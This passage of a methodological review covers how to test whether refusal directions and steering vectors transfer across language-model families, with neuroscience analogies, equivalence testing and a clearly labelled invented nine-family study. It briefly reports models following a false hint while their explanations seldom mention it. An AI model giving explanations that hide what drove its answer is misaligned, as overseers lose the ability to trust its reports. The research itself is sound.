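Even a good benchmark and a known family tree do not help if the recording misses the feature. In *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025) show that recording only some of a brain region's neurons systematically lowers CKA and CCA. They treat each recorded neuron as a random mixture of the whole population's activity. Under that assumption, the CKA between a complete population and a sample of N of its own neurons is approximately

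1 / √(1 + (P + 1)/N),

where P is the population's effective dimension. For the 110-direction model, P is about 36, so the score would be 0.59 with 20 neurons, 0.85 with 100 and 0.98 with 1,000. The same factor reduces the CKA with any other system that researchers have recorded in full. With 20 neurons, a true similarity of 0.8 would appear as about 0.47.

This bias is separate from the inflation of ordinary CKA scores when there are few stimuli. A comparison between a brain and a network can have both problems, which push the score in opposite directions. Murphy and colleagues corrected only for the inflation.

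In a small sample, patterns that account for much of the variance still stand out, but weaker ones blend into one another. Kang and colleagues correct for this by assuming that the population's variances follow a power law, estimating how much each pattern has blended with the others, and finding the underlying similarity that best explains the data. The correction can reliably recover only the strongest patterns.

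This may explain why Safaie and colleagues still found agreement between monkeys when they used recordings of as few as about 20 neurons, since their score used only the four best-matching combinations. A pattern with 0.5% of the variance, like the harm direction in the 110-direction model, would probably be lost in such a recording. Failing to find a weak pattern in two small recordings is therefore poor evidence that either brain lacks it.

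### Similar geometry, different mechanism

The main criticism of RSA is that two systems can have the same pattern of similarities for different reasons. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) demonstrates this by building two systems that receive objects as points in a plane. The first measures the similarity of two objects by the distance between their points, and the second by the angle between them at the origin.

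Suppose birds lie near (4, 1) and bicycles near (1, 4). The groups are far apart and in different directions from the origin, so both systems separate them, and the RSA score is high. If dogs lie near (1, 1) and aeroplanes near (4, 4), the groups are still far apart but lie in the same direction, so only the first system separates them, and the score falls even though neither system has changed. Dujmović and colleagues call the misleading high score a "mimic effect" and its dependence on the choice of stimuli a "modulation effect". They argue that both are likely in practice because standard image sets are organised into categories whose members share many features.

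The clusters in monkey IT may be partly an effect of this kind. *Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership* (Baldassi, Alemi-Neissi and colleagues, 2013) found that the shapes of objects explained the responses of monkey IT neurons better than their categories did. *Human Object-Similarity Judgments Reflect and Transcend the Primate-IT Object Representation* (Mur, Meys and colleagues, 2013) reported that people tend to judge objects as similar if the objects evoke similar activity in human IT. This links the geometry to behaviour, but people's judgments could also depend on shape, so it doesn't settle what IT represents.

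Scores for how well artificial networks predict brain activity have drawn similar criticism. Malhotra and Bowers examined Brain-Score, a benchmark that ranks networks partly by how well they predict activity in IT, in *Predicting brain activation does not license conclusions regarding DNN-brain alignment* (2024). They tested which visual features drive the predictions and concluded that accurate prediction is not a good measure of alignment between networks and brains. Nakamura and colleagues found that trained and untrained networks sometimes predicted a brain equally well but recovered different dimensions of its response.

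*Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) tested whether such comparisons can identify the right model. It used each of several networks to generate artificial judgments about triplets of images, then checked whether the network that best fitted the judgments was the one that had produced them. Even with millions of triplets, the method identified the correct network less than 80% of the time. Real data contain other sources of error too, so a slightly better fit is weak evidence that a network works like the brain.

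Supporters of these methods have defended a more modest claim. Kriegeskorte and colleagues wrote in 2008 that researchers need to combine RSA with a wide range of other methods, and that they could never formally exclude an explanation based on simple visual features. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that many authors use "similar representations" as shorthand for similar geometry, although readers may infer a shared mechanism.

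*Deep problems with neural network models of human vision* (Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues, 2022) widened the dispute by questioning whether deep networks are good models of vision at all. In a published commentary, Tal Golan, Kriegeskorte and others replied that deep networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses, so the failures of particular networks do not refute the approach. This is a fair defence of the research programme, but it doesn't make a high score better evidence for any particular network.

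Critics and defenders can largely agree that the remedy is to test cases where rival explanations make different predictions. Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, recommend changing the images in ways that theory suggests should matter. In the example above, adding dogs and aeroplanes to the birds and bicycles would distinguish the two systems. Crossed designs for deception prompts work the same way.

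### Where the comparison with species breaks down

Language models are in some ways much easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every number in an activation, so they avoid the bias that comes from recording a limited number of neurons, unless they discard dimensions themselves. They can run thousands of prompts without fatigue affecting the results, and change a single direction while leaving the rest of the activation alone, which no drug can do. They can also retrain a model with one factor changed, but can't rerun the evolution of a species. However, developers usually release only one training run of each large model. Researchers can therefore rarely use agreement between runs of the same model, the equivalent of agreement within a species, as a benchmark for the chat models that matter most for safety.

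Language models are much less independent than species. A monkey and a person learn to see from separate experience, whereas models from different developers learn from much of the same text, which increasingly includes the output of other models. If two models develop similar refusal directions, it may be because any capable model needs such a direction, or because both learned from many of the same refusals.

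Developers also transfer what one model has learned to another, by distilling it or by averaging the weights of two fine-tunes. Felsenstein's method assumes a tree in which lineages split and never rejoin, but a distilled or averaged model descends from two lineages. Bacteria, which pass genes between unrelated lineages, are a closer parallel than mammals. Biologists can often detect such transfers in DNA, but a model's weights may hold no clear record of which model's answers it was trained on. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a match between two finished models whether the shared feature arose independently in each or was copied from one to the other.

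## What would a complete test of universality look like?

Of the studies described so far, Sadeghi and Becker's came closest to a complete test. They fitted their maps on neutral text and fixed their thresholds in advance, but they had only three models and most of their pairings were inconclusive. A complete test would add more model families, stricter controls and a rule for generalising to untested models. The following design is a constructed example with invented model families and results.

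### One claim and a plan to test it

Suppose researchers want to test this claim: in most families of open chat models with 7 to 40 billion parameters, a refusal direction carried over from a reference model has about the same effect as the native direction. They could proceed as follows:

1. Define the population. List all eligible families, state how to count distilled and merged models, set three families aside for development, and draw nine others by lottery. The reference model comes from a development family.
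2. Fix the analysis. Use the development families to choose the layer, the token position, the steering strength and every threshold, then publish the plan before running any test model.
3. Estimate the refusal direction twice in each model, from two halves of a set of harmful and harmless requests with matching lengths, templates and grammatical forms. The agreement between the halves gives the ceiling.
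4. Fit a map from the reference model to each test model on 20,000 neutral texts, and check it on 4,000 others.
5. Carry across the refusal direction and the directions of 99 unrelated concepts, such as politeness. Measure the cosine of each with the test model's native refusal direction.
6. Add the native direction, the carried one and the 99 controls in turn while the model answers 1,200 new harmless requests, in formats that step 3 did not use. Scale all the directions to disturb the model equally on neutral text, and count the refusals.
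7. Pass a family only if the carried refusal direction has a higher cosine than at least 95% of the controls, causes more refusals than at least 95% of them, and has a recovered fraction whose 90% confidence interval lies between 0.80 and 1.25.
8. Publish every result, including the failures.

Making models refuse harmless requests tests the direction without weakening any safeguard. However, this test supports only a limited claim, because a direction that can cause refusal may not be the one the model normally uses.

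A complete test starts by stating which models the claim covers and in what respect they should agree, a step that interpretability papers skip more often than any other. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, points out that nobody has settled what a representative sample of language models would be, so it is unclear which untested models a finding covers. Trott also examined attention heads that look back one token, using nine training runs at each of four sizes of Pythia. These heads emerged at much the same point in training, after roughly 1,000 steps, but their positions in the network varied considerably more. Saying that the same heads appear in every run would therefore describe their timing well but not their location.

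A complete test fixes the analysis in advance because reasonable choices can lead to opposite conclusions. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) ran more than 7,500 defensible versions of an analysis that locates a behaviour within one model. Two versions picked at random disagreed 73% of the time. The most common conclusion was that the behaviour sits in early layers, and the next most common was that it sits in late layers. A researcher who chose among such analyses after seeing the results could support almost any claim about where two models match.

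A published plan does not help if unfavourable studies go unreported. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* includes a table that lists all 47 designs its author registered, shows where to find each one and identifies two that were never run. An early check found that the paper accounted for only 10 of the 44 designs registered by then, so even a careful researcher can lose track of most of them.

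### Nine families pass, then one fails

In family D, the model refuses 75% of the harmless requests under its native direction, 68% under the carried direction and 5% on average under the controls. The recovered fraction is (68 − 5) / (75 − 5) = 0.90. With 1,200 requests, its 90% interval extends about 0.04 on either side. The invented results for all nine families are:

| Family | Cosine with native direction | 95th percentile of controls | Ceiling | Recovered fraction (90% interval) |
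|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.97 (0.93–1.01) |
| B | 0.66 | 0.35 | 0.95 | 0.93 (0.89–0.97) |
| C | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 1.02 (0.98–1.06) |
| D | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.94 | 0.90 (0.86–0.94) |
| E | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.95 (0.91–0.99) |
| F | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.92 (0.88–0.96) |
| G | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.99 (0.95–1.03) |
| H | 0.60 | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.88 (0.84–0.92) |
| I | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.96 | 0.96 (0.92–1.00) |

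If the carried direction also causes more refusals than at least 95% of the controls in every family, all nine pass. The 95% lower bound on prevalence is then 0.05^(1/9), or 72%. This supports "most families" but not "nearly all", because the direction could still fail to transfer in more than a quarter of them. Allowing for a 5% chance that a family without the property passes by luck would lower the bound to 70%.

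The results support the claim that a refusal direction carried over from another model works about as well as the native one, but they don't justify the stronger geometric claim that the models have the same refusal direction. The cosines are well above those of unrelated concepts but well below the ceiling, and errors in the maps or real differences between the directions could explain the gap.

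Now suppose that family H's recovered fraction is 0.70, with an interval from 0.66 to 0.74. Family H then fails, and eight passes out of nine give a lower bound of 57%, which barely supports "most". A second failure would lower the bound to 45%, and the study could no longer support "most".

If other concepts also transfer badly to H, that suggests the map is at fault, and the researchers have not shown that H lacks the direction. But H has not passed either, and dropping it afterwards would raise the bound to 69% by discarding the one unfavourable result. The researchers could exclude families with poor maps only if the published plan contained such a rule, and the claim would then cover only families for which a good map exists.

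### Why a non-significant difference does not show sameness

Finding no significant difference between the carried and native directions does not show that they work equally well. Suppose a simpler study tests each direction on 40 requests, and the native direction causes refusal in 75% of cases, the carried one in 65% and the controls in 5%. An ordinary significance test comparing native and carried gives a p-value of about 0.33, but the recovered fraction is 0.86 with a 90% interval from 0.63 to 1.08. The data are compatible with both a perfect transfer and the loss of a third of the effect.

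With 1,200 requests and the same percentages, the difference becomes highly significant and the interval narrows to 0.82–0.90. The larger study shows that the carried direction is slightly weaker but still good enough under the rule in step 7. With a significance test alone, the smaller study would wrongly have looked like better evidence of universality.

The rule in step 7 is an equivalence test. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, describe the usual procedure, two one-sided tests. Researchers set a lower and an upper limit at the smallest differences that would matter, then try to reject both the hypothesis that the true difference is below the lower limit and the hypothesis that it is above the upper limit. If they reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that any remaining difference is too small to matter. This is the same as checking that the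 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the limits. If the interval crosses a limit, the result is inconclusive, and if it lies wholly outside them, the directions are not equivalent.

The conclusion depends on the margin. The range from 0.80 to 1.25 comes from pharmacology, which uses it to decide whether two versions of a drug are equivalent, and it may not suit refusal directions. A developer who wants to reuse a safety monitor might not accept losing a fifth of its effect. Sadeghi and Becker also used 0.8 as their threshold for strong sharing, with 0.5 as the limit for weak sharing, and acknowledge that these are round values. They applied these thresholds to point estimates rather than intervals. The steering directions they transferred between models kept between 44% and 93% of the native effect, so several would fail the rule in step 7 no matter how many prompts the study used.

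*Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), a study of how language models route text among their components, shows how much the equivalence margin matters. It compared the prediction errors of five designs and found that 5 of the 10 pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all 10 with a margin of 0.03. A sixth design, included because it should differ, had an interval from −0.041 to −0.025. It correctly failed the test at 0.03 but would have counted as equivalent at 0.05, the study's most generous margin.

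Researchers who choose an equivalence margin after seeing the data can nearly always find one that their results fall within. Bonás and colleagues added a margin of 7 percentage points at a reviewer's suggestion after seeing their results, so they rightly call the analysis exploratory. All five comparisons fell within that margin. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) instead reports the smallest margin its data would satisfy, to show which effects it can rule out, and does not claim equivalence.

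### Combining tests and correcting for searches

Each family in the example has to pass three tests at the 5% level. These tests need no correction for multiple testing, because a family that lacks any of the three properties has at most a 5% chance of passing the test for that property, and so at most a 5% chance of passing all three. The same logic applies to drug trials that must show a benefit on every main outcome. The FDA, the US drug regulator, says that testing several outcomes in such trials does not raise the error rate.

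A claim needs a correction for multiple tests if any one success would be enough to support it, but not if every test has to agree. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) applies both rules. It adjusts for all six configurations when claiming that a vector is specific to one ethical framework in at least one of them. It makes no adjustment when claiming that none of a model's configurations reaches a certain effect.

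The usual adjustment is Holm's method. Suppose researchers test four behaviours and obtain p-values of 0.004 for refusal, 0.015 for deception, 0.03 for sycophancy and 0.20 for misalignment. They compare the smallest with 0.05/4, the next with 0.05/3, then 0.05/2 and 0.05/1, and stop at the first failure. Refusal and deception pass, since 0.015 is below 0.0167. Sycophancy fails because 0.03 is above 0.025. With the simpler Bonferroni correction, they would compare all four with 0.0125, and only refusal would pass.

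Prevalence bounds also need to be corrected for multiple comparisons. If the nine-family study covered four behaviours and reported a bound for each, the researchers would divide 0.05 by four and use 0.0125. If all nine families passed for a behaviour, the lower bound on prevalence would then be 61% instead of 72%.

Layers are easier to handle because step 2 fixes them before the test. Researchers who instead search for the best layer in each test model have to repeat the search for every control.

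### Could the study have given another answer?

A study that must pass every test can easily fail for lack of data. Suppose the true recovered fraction is 0.90 in every family. With 400 requests per direction, each family has about a 75% chance of passing the equivalence test, but all nine pass only 7% of the time, so most such studies would wrongly find a failure in at least one family. With 1,200 requests, each family passes about 99% of the time and all nine pass about 90% of the time, which is why the example uses that number. The chance of a complete pass would be somewhat lower, because the other two tests also need enough data.

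Using too few controls, like using too few shuffles, can make it impossible for a test to reach its significance threshold. In their study of a vector against sycophancy, Luo and colleagues first drew 100 random directions from each of three families of controls. The smallest possible p-value after correction was 3/101, or about 0.03, which was above their threshold of 0.01. They noticed this before the main study and increased the number of directions to 320 per family.

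They also checked that a real effect could pass all their tests. A vector that makes a model continue English text in French passed in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Without this positive control, the sycophancy vector's failure might have meant only that no vector could pass. In the nine-family study, a vector for the language of the response could be the positive control.

A negative control tests whether the study can detect a failure. In a development family, the researchers could mix the native refusal direction with random ones until it has only 60% of its original effect, then test the result as if it came from another model. This weakened direction should fail the equivalence test nearly every time. If it doesn't, nine passes would be weak evidence of universality. The researchers should also run a control for the geometry test by fitting the map on mismatched texts, which should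 make that test fail too.

### How much evidence each claim needs

The nine-family design is necessary only for a claim about most families. Other fields have drawn up scales that tie the wording of a claim to its evidence. In one for brain imaging, from *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), a result that survives every check within one dataset is a "validated internal result", and researchers may not call it externally validated until it holds in other data. A similar scale for directions could look like this:

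| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| This direction controls refusal in model A | On new prompts, it outperforms control directions that disturb the model equally |
| The same recipe works in these models | A recipe fixed in advance passes that test in every model tried |
| The directions of A and B are related | After a map fitted on neutral text, their cosine exceeds that of unrelated concepts |
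| A's direction does the same work in B | It outperforms the controls, and its recovered fraction lies within a preset margin |
| It does so in most families | Five families drawn at random, all passing, or eight with one failure |
| It does so in at least 90% of families | 29 families drawn at random, all passing, or 46 with one failure |
| It will do so in future models | A published prediction that holds in models released later |

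"Most" here means more than half. *Within-participant statistics for cognitive science* recommends prevalence estimates for small studies of people and notes that the approach also applies to neural networks. It calls the hypothesis that fewer than half of people have an effect the "majority null". Five families are enough to reject the equivalent hypothesis for models if all five pass, because the chance of that would be about 3% if half of all families lacked the property.

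### The standard in "What Would Falsify It?"

The closest published standard, in *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026), is for a different claim, that a model uses a particular piece of information when it explains its own answer. Eftekharizadeh added a false hint to multiple-choice questions, in the form of a sentence in which an expert endorses a wrong option. Three models chose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often with the hint, but their explanations seldom mentioned the hint. Eftekharizadeh then looked for a direction that encodes which option the hint named and tested whether changing it altered the explanation.

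The central requirement is a control that goes through the same procedure as the real direction but carries no information about the variable. A finding counts only if the real direction has a measurable effect, the control reproduces less than half of that effect even at the upper end of the confidence interval, and the control's own effect is close to zero.

In Llama-3.2-3B, the result depended on the choice of control. The hint's direction predicted the activations very well (R² of 0.95), and removing it changed the explanation more than removing random directions with the same covariance as the activations. But directions fitted with scrambled hint labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, so the finding failed this second control. That failure would be less damaging if these directions were nearly the same as the real one, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment. The cosines between the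 scrambled-label directions and the real one would show whether they were.

The third condition was less demanding, since it allowed the control an effect of up to 0.10 on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the hint. The largest effect of any real direction was about 0.003, so a control could have been thirty times as strong and still have passed.

Eftekharizadeh fixed the rules in advance and analysed the final test data once. This mattered for a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B. Removing the direction had an effect whose interval excluded zero on preliminary data, but the effect disappeared on the test data. Replacing the direction met all three conditions, but it changed the activations roughly three times as much as with scrambled directions and 12 times as much as with random ones, so the size of the change might explain the result. Eftekharizadeh reports the result as a pass and notes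 this objection.

A test of universality should adopt the scrambled-label control. It should also adopt the check on the size of each change, because scaling directions to disturb neutral text equally, as in step 6, does not guarantee that they change the activations equally on the test prompts. Finally, it should treat a failed test as "not established" rather than "absent", as the nine-family study would for family H.

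The standard does not test whether models share a direction, so every model tested could have a direction that meets it, even if those directions differ. It includes no map between models, no comparison with a native direction and no rule for generalising. The four models tested come from two families, and Eftekharizadeh reports each one separately.

### Reporting standards for interpretability

Interpretability researchers have not adopted a general standard. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, still lists the lack of standard evaluation and reporting among the field's main problems. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) examined 186 claims in 50 papers and found that readers could read about half of them as stronger than the evidence supported. It attributes this mostly to loose use of words such as "encodes" and "mediates", and offers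 a checklist for matching a claim's wording to its evidence.

Lin and Liu (2026) make the most specific proposal, in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*. They want authors to state in the abstract whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain what follows if an assumption fails. For a transferred direction, one assumption would be that the map does not itself supply the target model's direction, which authors could test by refitting the map on shuffled pairs.

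Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a section on such assumptions, but the two people who coded those papers read only titles, abstracts and basic details, where such a section would not appear. Better evidence comes from a smaller audit of the main text of ten papers, which also found no such section. Lin and Liu's proposal would make the weak points of a universality claim easier to find, but an author could follow it fully while testing only one model.

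### Are such standards too costly?

The nine-family study needs about 1.1 million short answers, nearly all of them for the 99 controls. Running each control on 200 requests instead of 1,200 would reduce the total to about 200,000. Finding nine independent families is harder than generating the answers, and most researchers cannot include the largest proprietary models. Developers may also have replaced every model in the study by the time it is complete.

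*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) answers several objections to standards. It argues that standards for general approaches such as steering will last even in a fast-moving field, because these approaches persist while particular techniques come and go. To avoid stifling exploration, it says, guidelines should set only minimal requirements and remain open to revision. It concedes that exhaustive checks may become too expensive for the largest models.

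The first reply is only partly convincing for universality, because a claim about a population of models goes out of date when the population changes, even if the method remains sound. Researchers would need to test new model families to keep a prevalence estimate from 2026 current. They could add these families one at a time under the original plan, which takes far less work than starting again.

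The objection is strongest against a rule that every study must meet the full standard, which would suppress useful early work, including the work behind most of what is known about refusal directions. It has little force if researchers scale their claims to their evidence. A group with two models can choose its layers in advance, fit a map on neutral text, test unrelated concepts as controls and report that a direction from one model has the same effect in the other. Most of these precautions take planning rather than computing power. Testing many model families takes the most resources, and it is necessary only when researchers want to claim that a direction holds in "most models" or is "universal".
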